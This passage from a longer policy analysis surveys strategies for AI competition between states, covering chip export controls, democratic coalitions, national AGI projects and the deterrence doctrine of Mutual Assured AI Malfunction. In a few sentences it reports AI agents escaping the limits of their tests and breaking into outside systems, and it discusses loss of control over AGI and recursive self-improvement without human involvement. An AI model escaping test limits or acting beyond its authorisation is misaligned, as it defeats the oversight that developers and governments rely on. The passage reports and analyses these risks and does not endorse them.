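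In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that a balance of power would not be enough. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. He also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country that fell behind, because powerful AI might find hidden submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Even if rival powers balanced each other, each could still use AI to repress its own population.

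His June 2026 proposal, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is broader. The members would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another and cooperate on job losses. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The group would start with democracies and then admit less similar countries that met its standards.

| Coalition | What members share | What they withhold | How an outsider joins |
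|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | Principles and a voluntary code | Nothing | By supporting the principles |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Trade in advanced chips | Advanced chips | By passing checks on its regulation |
| Entente, 2024 | A secure supply chain, then AI's benefits | Chips and chipmaking machines | By supporting the coalition's strategy |
| Amodei's coalition, June 2026 | Chips, safety rules, defence, AI's benefits | Chips and chipmaking machines | By meeting its standards, including a rejection of AI-powered repression |

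The entente is a closed coalition that promises to open later. The order of the steps matters because outsiders have reason to accept the coalition's terms in the fifth step only if the earlier steps have given it a lead.

### Chip controls as strategy

The entente's main instrument is control over chip exports. Amodei calls chips and chipmaking tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and thinks withholding them from China may be the single most important thing democracies can do. A country with fewer chips can train fewer large models and run fewer copies of the models it has.

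Since October 2022, companies have needed a US licence to sell chips above certain performance levels to China. The rules also apply to foreign manufacturers, because most chip factories use American technology. The Netherlands and Japan restrict sales of their own chipmaking machines.

The closest the United States has come to a chip club was a rule the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It let close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, capped sales to most other countries and continued to block sales to China. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

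Washington then loosened the controls on China itself. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip much stronger than those it had been allowed to sell there, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. That month Amodei compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. He also said US policymakers had largely rejected what he proposed. By June, Congress was considering two bills to tighten the controls, MATCH and OVERWATCH, which Amodei called a good first step.

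Defenders of chip sales argue that the United States wins if the world, including China, depends on American technology. They add that controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese chipmakers. Amodei replies that China is determined to build its own chip industry anyway, so sales just help it during the years that matter most. He is probably right about China's intentions. But Chinese chipmakers also earn more when Nvidia is absent, and that could shorten the delay the controls cause.

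### How long a lead could last

Amodei does not expect chip export controls to delay China by more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own advanced chips. His strategy therefore depends on powerful AI arriving soon. If it took 15 years, the controls might have done little except make China self-sufficient in chips.

The lead in models may also be much shorter than the lead in chips. MIRI put the lead in models at about six months. A rough calculation from the US lead in supercomputers and yearly gains in training efficiency gives a longer estimate. A developer with a fifth of the computing power, whose training efficiency triples each year, could match today's best model in about a year and a half, even without new chips. The calculation assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms and put the same share of their chips into one model.

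Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. A lead of six or 18 months would not obviously give that kind of advantage, though it might if AI systems were already speeding up their own development. Much of his case therefore depends on the lead growing by itself.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, shares MIRI's view that the winner would lose too. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose if either crosses the finish line.

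The race Tegmark describes ends at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He expects developers to build it before anyone knows how to control it, because companies spend much less on control than on capability, and because safety training mostly teaches models not to say harmful things, which may leave their goals unchanged. He argues that if the United States and its allies race, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will cut corners on safety. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI.

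He would have countries go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, meaning AI that people can control and use for specific goals, such as designing drugs or driving cars. Each government would set safety standards out of self-interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Developers could not release AGI, or in the most dangerous cases build it, until they could show with numbers that it was safe. Once the United States and China each had such rules, both would have an interest in making other countries follow them.

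This plan's main attraction is that it does not need trust at the start. But each government has to believe that AGI would be uncontrollable even in its own hands. If only China believed this, it would stop while the United States kept racing. The line between tools and AGI is also harder to draw now than in 2024, because companies sell general-purpose agents for everyday work, and some of those agents have escaped the limits of their tests.

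In January 2026 Amodei accepted part of the criticism. He wrote that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of autocracies. But he thinks stopping is impossible, because authoritarian governments would carry on and nobody could make them stop. He would slow rivals with chip controls, then use some of the lead to build powerful AI more carefully.

That is a better answer than a promise to win safely, but chip controls are not enough to make it work. A lead over China does not give an American company time to be careful if another American company is a few weeks behind. Amodei recognizes this and wants industry standards and regulation to limit the race between companies in democracies. In the United States, federal oversight of frontier models is still mostly voluntary, so competition could use up the time meant for safety research.

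The two men also differ over which disaster is more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, racing raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 25% and lowers the chance of a lasting global tyranny from 40% to 10%. Racing then looks better unless losing control is more than twice as bad as tyranny. If racing instead raised the chance of losing control to 70%, it would look better only if tyranny were more than twice as bad as losing control. Neither man has published figures that would settle the matter.

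Amodei has a commercial interest in the policies he recommends. Anthropic supplies AI to US defence and intelligence agencies, and chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia has the opposite interest because chip controls limit its sales. Tegmark raised the possibility that arguments for scaling quickly are self-serving, but did not pursue it.

### What rivals would have to accept

China's government regards the controls as containment, an attempt to hold back its whole economy, so it objects to exclusive blocs in its own proposals for AI governance. US officials have usually said that the controls are narrow and aimed at military uses.

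The Chinese reading fits the entente, whether or not it fits US policy. Amodei wrote in January that a dominant coalition could "contain" autocracies, and that democracies should use their intelligence services to weaken those regimes from the inside. In June he wrote again of containing and outcompeting repressive regimes. A Chinese official who read these essays would have good reason to think the coalition was targeting the Communist Party's hold on power.

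That official would find the terms hard to recommend. The June proposal requires members to reject AI-powered repression, which for China would mean giving up surveillance that helps the party rule. This condition is hard to reconcile with the promise that members keep full authority over their own affairs, since most governments consider how they watch their citizens an internal matter.

History also gives some reason for doubt. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and the Soviet Union did not give up competing with it. Amodei could answer that a lead in AI might grow because AI, unlike a bomb, could help design its successors. But the more decisive the lead is likely to be, the more reason China has to attack or sabotage the coalition's projects before the coalition secures that lead.

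The offer may work better on countries that have not chosen a side. A government that needs computing power and medicines might accept the conditions, particularly if it does little surveillance. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join, but says the coalition would be worth building even if some countries never did, because democracies would be in the strongest position to compete. In that case, the last step of the entente would never happen, and the first four would continue indefinitely.

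### Whether the leaders deserve the lead

The entente also assumes that democracies would use their advantage well. Current Affairs, an American left-wing magazine, called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic". Its writer pointed out that the United States had just invaded one sovereign country and was trying to starve another into submission. Some democracies start wars, and a state can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries.

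Amodei partly agrees. In January he listed democracies with advanced AI second among those who might misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. He compares an armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and worries that a handful of people could one day command an army of drones. In June he added a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons.

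These limits would make the entente much safer, but they depend on each member passing and obeying its own laws, and Amodei admits that existing safeguards are eroding in some democracies. The coalition could threaten to expel a member that broke the rules, but this would mean little to the United States, which would supply most of the computing power.

A more practical worry for allies is that Washington might change its mind, as it did in June 2026 over foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. Chip policy has been no steadier. The coalition would ask the Netherlands to forgo sales of chipmaking machines to China, while Nvidia can apply to sell advanced chips there. The United States has also approved large chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are monarchies, so access to American chips already extends beyond democracies.

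### Middle powers without Washington or Beijing

Some governments would rather not depend on either leader. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Canada was working with like-minded democracies on AI to avoid having to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. Countries like Canada, France, Japan and South Korea are often called middle powers because they have influence but cannot set the rules alone.

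Macron's plan to build an open-source frontier model together is the most ambitious version. Its members would share the cost and let everyone use the result, so the coalition would have nothing to withhold from outsiders. But it would have to pay for a very large data centre and fill it with chips that the United States can refuse to license. A cheaper model, some way behind the frontier, would still give the members something to use if an American company cut them off.

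Middle powers have something to bargain with. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need. Together they could refuse to sell to any country, including the United States, that rejected common safety rules. Such a closed coalition would be aimed partly at its members' main protector. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on American forces for their defence and are unlikely to risk that protection over AI rules while they feel threatened by China or North Korea.

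Market access is a safer form of pressure, and both the EU's AI Act and Macron's proposal for the Paris Call rely on it. But it gives little influence over a model that a laboratory in California or Beijing keeps for its own use.

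## National projects to build advanced AI first

A government that doesn't want to share decisions with allies can try to build the most advanced AI first through its own national project. That government would decide by itself how to use its lead, whereas members of a coalition would share the lead and have some say over its use. Under laissez-faire, companies may race just as hard, but no official sets their goal or can make them change course. Export controls alone are not a national project, because they hold back rivals without directing anyone at home.

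### How far the state goes

In the national projects with the least state control, the government helps pay for chips, electricity or research, or promises to buy the results, and companies decide what to train. In a public–private partnership, contracts give officials a say over goals and security, while companies keep their staff and much of their property. In a state-run laboratory, officials control the research and the state owns the models.

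A subsidised company that wanted to move half its chips from its next frontier model to a video generator could do so, though it might lose some money. In a partnership, the contract might forbid the move, and in a state laboratory an official would decide.

People who call for a "Manhattan Project for AI" often mean a partnership between government and companies. The original project also relied on companies such as DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium plant, though the government owned the plant and its output.

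### The American case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He calls this claim mainly descriptive, but he also argues that a government project is the only sane option.

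He argues that superintelligence could make the whole US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, so a lead of months might decide a war. He also thinks no chief executive should control such power, just as none should control a nuclear arsenal. In his view, a startup could not stop Chinese spies from stealing its models, and competing companies would struggle to slow down when safety tests gave unclear results, whereas a single project could use some of its lead to proceed more cautiously.

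Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, similar to Boeing's relationship with the Defense Department. He does not expect the army to employ the researchers, though he allows that it might. Companies would sell civilian products once the initial danger had passed. He would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. This overlaps with the entente, but the US government would run the project and, if necessary, enforce the ban on everyone else.

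He expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI systems hacking critical infrastructure on their own, to push the US government towards a national project in about 2026 or 2027. In 2026 AI agents did break into outside systems, though not critical infrastructure, and the White House responded with a voluntary accord. He may still be right, because the period he named has not ended.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot make law, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The proposal came first among the 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority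 grade, which requires suppliers to fill those orders before others.

The commission defined AGI both as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and as AI that would surpass the sharpest minds at every task. The second is a much harder target, close to superintelligence. The commission's evidence about China is also too weak to support its recommendation. Its introduction describes Chinese subsidies for AI alongside those for chips, aviation, batteries and robotics. These subsidies are evidence of an ambitious industrial policy, but not of a crash programme to build AGI.

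Commissioners were still promoting the project in early 2025. Axios (2025) noted that neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate AI much at the time.

### What Washington has done since

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project but does not mention AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and federal scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it, and use AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them.

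Genesis is a partnership that aims to speed up science. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who runs it, hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that his office received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in its first year. The teams usually keep their inventions, and the government gets rights to use them.

The Genesis Mission's budget is also small compared with the Manhattan Project's. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft offered about $468 million for Genesis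 work. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* cites Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of US national income a year at their peaks, which would be about $100 billion a year today. It notes that the private Stargate data-centre programme had commitments of roughly that size.

The historian Adam Tooze finds the comparison with the Manhattan Project unhelpful. He argues that scientists, soldiers and officials ran the wartime project, while the leading figures in AI are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest. Aschenbrenner wants the government to take charge because private companies now lead, so the comparison fits his proposal better than it fits Genesis.

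The US government mostly buys from and supervises the frontier AI companies. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force coordinates federal agencies rather than building AI, and has 120 days to advise the president, including on whether laboratories should have to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton wants the government to be the "cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). Policing AI companies in this way is far from running a national project.

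### China's programme and sovereign AI

China's government directs its AI industry more than the US government does. In 2017 it published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024 and an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan in 2025. But private companies build most of the leading models, and a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's.

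Beijing also accepts trade-offs that a government racing for AGI might avoid. In 2025, regulators told large Chinese technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, according to the Financial Times. This helped domestic chipmakers but left AI developers with fewer options. The 2025 "AI Plus" plan concentrated on spreading AI through industry and public services. A secret project remains possible, but the published record fits a drive for self-sufficiency and industrial leadership better than a race to build superintelligence.

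Smaller states use the term "sovereign AI" for plans to own some of the computing power, data or models they depend on. India subsidises the rent that developers pay for chips. South Korea chose five company-led teams in 2025 to build national models, planned to drop the weaker teams in stages, and aimed for at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi built the Falcon models. Swiss public universities released the Apertus model in 2025.

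| Programme | Form | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| The US commission's proposal | Long contracts and priority orders for companies | AGI first |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Joint venture under government direction | Superintelligence first |
| Genesis Mission | Partnership | Faster science |
| China's programme | Subsidies, with strong state direction | Industrial leadership, self-sufficiency |
| South Korea's national models | Subsidised competition | Models close to the frontier |
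| Falcon, Apertus | Public laboratories | Capacity at home |

The most state-run programmes in the table are among the least focused on racing. A country that aims for 95% of someone else's performance is trying to avoid dependence rather than to be first, so most sovereign AI plans are not national projects as defined here. Nearly all of them need foreign chips, so the independence they offer is partial. A government could want sovereign AI, which is about who owns the technology, without holding the sovereignty-first view, which is about who makes the rules, and vice versa.

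### Would a lead be decisive?

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months might be decisive, but he also expects that the United States would need years to replace its forces with new ones. A rival six months behind would have its own superintelligence well before then. He could answer that superintelligent AI would speed up the factories, and that hacking needs no factories. This is possible, but then whether a short lead is enough depends on how fast AI can change the physical world, which nobody has measured. If rivals believe a short lead is enough anyway, they have the same motive to sabotage the project as they would have to sabotage the entente.

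Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, list seven things a US project would have to do: stay ahead of other countries, keep advanced AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome any limits on hardware or software, avoid building AI with the wrong goals, turn its technical lead into a decisive one, and prevent a power grab at home. If it had an independent 80% chance of managing each, it would have about a 21% chance of managing all seven. The 80% figure is invented, and the tasks are not independent, since a competent project would probably do well at several of them. Still, the calculation illustrates why staying ahead of other countries would not be enough to succeed.

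Aschenbrenner takes seriously MIRI's objection that even the winner of the race would lose control of its AI. He imagines officials wondering whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look unclear. Barnett and Scher think the understanding needed to keep control could take decades. If Aschenbrenner is right about the difficulty, a lead over China might provide enough time, but no plausible lead would last for decades.

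### Would a state guard the models better?

Governments can protect AI projects in ways that companies cannot, such as by vetting staff against intelligence files and defending data centres with soldiers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Public evidence for so broad a claim is limited. In 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers, but that case is little evidence that other laboratories have been penetrated.

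Governments also lose secrets. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and other attackers soon used one in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. *America's Superintelligence Project* concedes that a national project would be hard to secure. A government could also lend companies its vetting and counterintelligence without merging them, so the need for better security does not by itself justify a single project.

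### One project or several?

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, compared a single project with several competing companies. Merging American companies would end the race between them, but it could intensify the race with China, since the Chinese government might find one state-backed project more threatening than several businesses. Hadshar and Davidson were unsure which effect would be larger.

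A simple calculation supports their doubt. Suppose three companies have equal computing power and training efficiency triples each year, the rate assumed in MIRI's draft treaty. Merging them would triple the computation available for one model, equivalent to about a year of efficiency gains. Depending on its orders, the merged project could wait up to a year without falling behind where a single company would have been, or it could have the more powerful model a year early.

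Hadshar and Davidson tentatively leaned against centralising, and their main worry was the concentration of power. With several projects, each company can watch the others, and customers and officials can turn to a competitor. With a single project, the few people controlling the most capable systems might have no rival with comparable ones. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argues that courts, elections and soldiers' refusal to obey illegal orders have restrained the US government for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed their first test. But those restraints depend on people being able to refuse, and they would weaken if AI replaced soldiers and officials.

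### A project begun for safety

Some people want state control of AI for reasons other than beating a rival. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026), a national security journalist, wants the United States to nationalise AI companies because he considers them a danger to people's lives, jobs and freedom. Nationalisation is the strongest form of state control, but it is a national project only if the state then races to build advanced AI first. Ackerman also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Confiscation could complete that process unless the law kept the models away from the military.

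The Manhattan Project shows how a defensive purpose can change. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined because he feared a German bomb. He left in late 1944, once it was clear that Germany was not close to having one, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. By the time Germany surrendered, thousands of people and several government departments had reasons to finish the bomb. The United States tested its first one two months later and then used two against Japan.

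It is useful to ask whether a project begun for safety would stop if its rivals did. If it would, Congress could write that commitment into law, along with a limit on training and a ban on military use, though a later Congress could repeal all three. Secrecy is a harder problem, because the measures that protect the project from spies also shield it from critics. Aschenbrenner points out that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's leaders. That would give senators a say over who runs the project, but not over what it does afterwards.

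Foreign inspectors would be a stronger safeguard. They could count chips and check the size of training runs without seeing the weights, much as in MIRI's draft treaty. A government that let them in would give up its chance of a secret lead. If it kept them out, its rivals would have to plan for a bid for dominance, whatever the project's founders had intended.

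## Mutual deterrence between rival AI powers

A government that feared a rival's national AI project could try to sabotage it. Supporters of mutual deterrence want states to make that threat known so that nobody attempts to gain dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The CAIS Action Fund, which has urged policymakers to adopt the strategy, is the campaigning arm of Hendrycks's nonprofit.

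### Why sabotage might already be the default

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would sabotage a bid for dominance whether or not anyone adopted their strategy. A government watching a rival approach superintelligence would fear that the rival could overpower everyone else if it kept control of the system, and that the system would endanger every country if the rival lost control. A promise of peaceful use would not reassure other governments, because no one could enforce it once the rival was dominant.

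Sabotage also looks feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the largest data centres are hard to put underground because of their size and heat, that most laboratories have poor security, and that chip supply chains are fragile. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would have to spend time and money on them while its competitors spent theirs on better models.

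The proposed responses escalate from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities that go beyond AI. A rival that backed down early would avoid the worst of them. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not advocating attacks. They want states to tell each other what would provoke a response, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services.

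Oscar Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates the forecast that sabotage is the default from the position that the standoff should be stabilised. It estimates probabilities for the forecast, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%, which is far from a default, though these are one researcher's guesses.

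Historical cases offer mixed support for the forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. In 1963 and 1964, US officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it, even though China could not have struck the United States. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

### Competing without a bid for dominance

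Deterrence is one of three pillars in the strategy. Another is non-proliferation, which means keeping advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. The United States and China could cooperate on this while remaining rivals, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The third is competitiveness. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its own chips, for example, and to use AI widely in its economy and armed forces.

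"Superintelligence Strategy" rejects a US national project to reach superintelligence first, because China would notice and respond, bringing about the conflict the project was meant to win. It also rejects a moratorium with no means of enforcement. Under the deterrence regime it describes, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), companies could continue to improve their models as long as no state tried to use a lead to dominate the others.

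*Superintelligence Strategy* gives the highest priority to deterring "intelligence recursion", its term for recursive self-improvement with no human involvement. But a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, so ordinary competition brings both countries closer to recursion.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence and from a treaty

Nuclear deterrence is what strategists call deterrence by punishment. Each side keeps enough protected weapons to destroy the other even if it is hit first, so neither gains by starting a war. MAIM is deterrence by denial, in which states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, and the target mainly loses the project.

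A government can respond to a nuclear attack after it happens, but under MAIM it has to predict whether a project that may look like any other is a bid for dominance. Michael Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence, because the superpowers avoided war partly because striking first was useless, while MAIM only works if striking first is effective. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they never meant the comparison to be exact, and that the risk of sabotage can discourage a project even if the saboteur never retaliates or reveals who it is.

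Unlike a treaty, a threat of sabotage does not require other states' consent, so MAIM is available even while the United States rejects global rules. The drawback is that the target has not accepted any limits and may disagree about what would violate them.

### When the threat is credible

A government has reason to carry out sabotage only if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that sabotage works in time, L is the loss the government would suffer from a rival's dominance, and C is the expected cost of retaliation. The rival has to believe this too, or the threat will not deter it. In the three cases below, L is 100 units of harm, and all the numbers are invented.

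| Case | p | p × L | C | Is the threat credible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert cyberattack, project found early | 50% | 50 | 10 | Yes |
| Missile strike, project found early | 70% | 70 | 80 | No |
| Covert cyberattack, project found late | 5% | 5 | 10 | No |

In the missile case, the expected harm of 80 comes from a 20% chance of a nuclear war that leaders consider four times as bad as a rival's dominance. If they considered the two equally bad, the expected harm would be 20 and the threat would be credible. The same threat can therefore be a bluff from one government and serious from another, and the target has to guess which it faces.

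Even the threat of a low-cost attack fails if detection comes late, because by then the developer may have copied the nearly finished model to other sites and could restore it afterward. With a cost of 10, the attack would need more than a 10% chance of success to be worthwhile.

Early detection creates the opposite problem. The calculation assumes that the project would certainly bring dominance, but officials who found it early might put the chance at only one in five. The expected loss would then be 20 rather than 100, so in the first case p × L would fall from 50 to 10, which only equals the cost. As a project advances, governments become surer that it is dangerous and less able to stop it. The threat is credible only if there is a period when they are sure enough and can still act.

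A credible threat may still fail to deter. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state that stops voluntarily loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose to sabotage, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that threats aimed at recursion could push it towards less risky methods. These pressures would probably slow a determined government, but it might still continue.

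### Can rivals see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, describes four obstacles to monitoring a rival's AI progress in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Chips and data centres are imperfect signs of progress, as DeepSeek showed in January 2025 when its R1 model surprised American officials. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. The work is spread across many laboratories and sites. Spying may also cause a crisis, because a rival cannot easily tell whether an agent is checking on a model or stealing it.

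Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. In Arnold's example, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, Washington mistakes this for a race to superintelligence, and American sabotage starts a conflict. If Washington instead missed a new Chinese training method, China could become dominant before anyone responded. Each side might also attack early because it expected the other to do so.

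Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They expect recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line, the point at which a state would respond, need not be exact. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down to test the threshold.

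The comparison with the power grid is weak, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while recursive self-improvement could begin inside a laboratory with no outward sign. It may not have a clear beginning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that its early stages may already be here, given how much engineering AI coding agents do. A developer could hand a little more research to AI each month without giving its rivals an obvious moment to object.

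### Can sabotage do more than delay?

David Abecassis, who also worked on MIRI's draft treaty, tested the proposal against seven conditions in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025):

1. A state cannot do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line.
2. Others can monitor the red line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They are able to carry out the threat.
5. They are willing to.
6. The threatened cost outweighs the possible gain.
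7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis found the red lines to be the main weakness. He also doubts that sabotage can stop a project, since a developer can restore the last good copy of a model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have hit. In the war games he has seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed AI development but never halted it. He admits that this is a small sample, and players' assumptions about sabotage may have decided the result.

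If attacks on AI projects only cause delay, a state would have to threaten something worse to deter its rival. That would move MAIM from denial towards punishment, and C in the formula would rise because the rival would have more reason to hit back. Delay could still be enough if the saboteur used the time to catch up. Delay would be worth much less to a country such as Russia, which Delaney notes cannot otherwise compete in AI.

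Rehman and colleagues were most worried about escalation, and feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". According to Mazarr, one of the three, they argued that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI sites without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from building superintelligence, and that clear escalation ladders and inspections would reduce it. Their answer supports their forecast better than their advice, because leaving data centres exposed, as they recommend, also makes a mistaken attack easier.

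### What researchers proposed next

Later RAND work moves away from sabotage. Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China pledge not to attack each other's AI progress, watch each other closely, avoid falling far behind, and protect their societies and data centres. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to make the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry.

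Hendrycks and colleagues want projects to stay vulnerable, so these plans would undo MAIM. Hiding and fortifying data centres lowers p, and a policy of punishing saboteurs raises C. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks a US strategy for deterring theft and sabotage tenth in importance. If p were small and C large, the threat of sabotage would no longer restrain anyone, including the United States.

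Mazarr can accept this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single project would suddenly dominate. He reports that neither government seems to be planning for a sudden threshold, and that Chinese experts mostly see a long competition over how widely countries use AI. This is evidence against the claim that MAIM is already the default, but he concedes that leaders who came to believe in a sudden threshold might behave as MAIM predicts.

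Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear weapons. But they argue that even an unjustified fear of losing those weapons could make a government quick to attack in a crisis. They also note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might overrate its own chances in a war.

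### A rival to agreements or a preparation for them?

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an "organic pathway toward cooperation". Wary governments would reject a halt unless they could detect cheating and stop it, and the threat of sabotage gives each side a reason to let inspectors in. MIRI's draft treaty also relies on sabotage and force as a last resort, so its supporters already accept part of the argument. Hendrycks and colleagues want states not to fortify their AI projects, which has a Cold War precedent. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, which kept both vulnerable.

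Abecassis argues that this reasoning is circular. Governments would threaten to respond when a rival crossed a red line, but they could not detect the crossing without the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure. He would move the red lines back to things that outsiders can observe, such as advanced chip factories and large concentrations of chips. That would make the threat much more workable, but it would also stop or delay a lot of useful AI, which the competitiveness pillar is meant to protect. Governments would then be monitoring nearly the same things as under MIRI's treaty, and the main difference would be that countries consent to a treaty.

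Threats can also make agreements harder to reach. A register of data centres helps inspectors but also gives attackers a list of targets, so a government that expects sabotage has a reason to leave its most important sites off it. India and Pakistan dealt with a similar problem in 1988 by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every year since 1992.

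States could copy this by promising not to attack declared AI sites, with no such promise for undeclared ones. Governments would then have a reason to declare their sites, and they could use the US–China incident channel to raise suspicions about undeclared ones. But a country could also bid for dominance at a declared site, where the promise would protect it unless inspectors had the power to stop the work. Research into verification would help, and Delaney recommends it both to supporters of MAIM and to people who would rather the United States raced ahead.

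## Rejecting international control: accelerationists and defenders of national sovereignty

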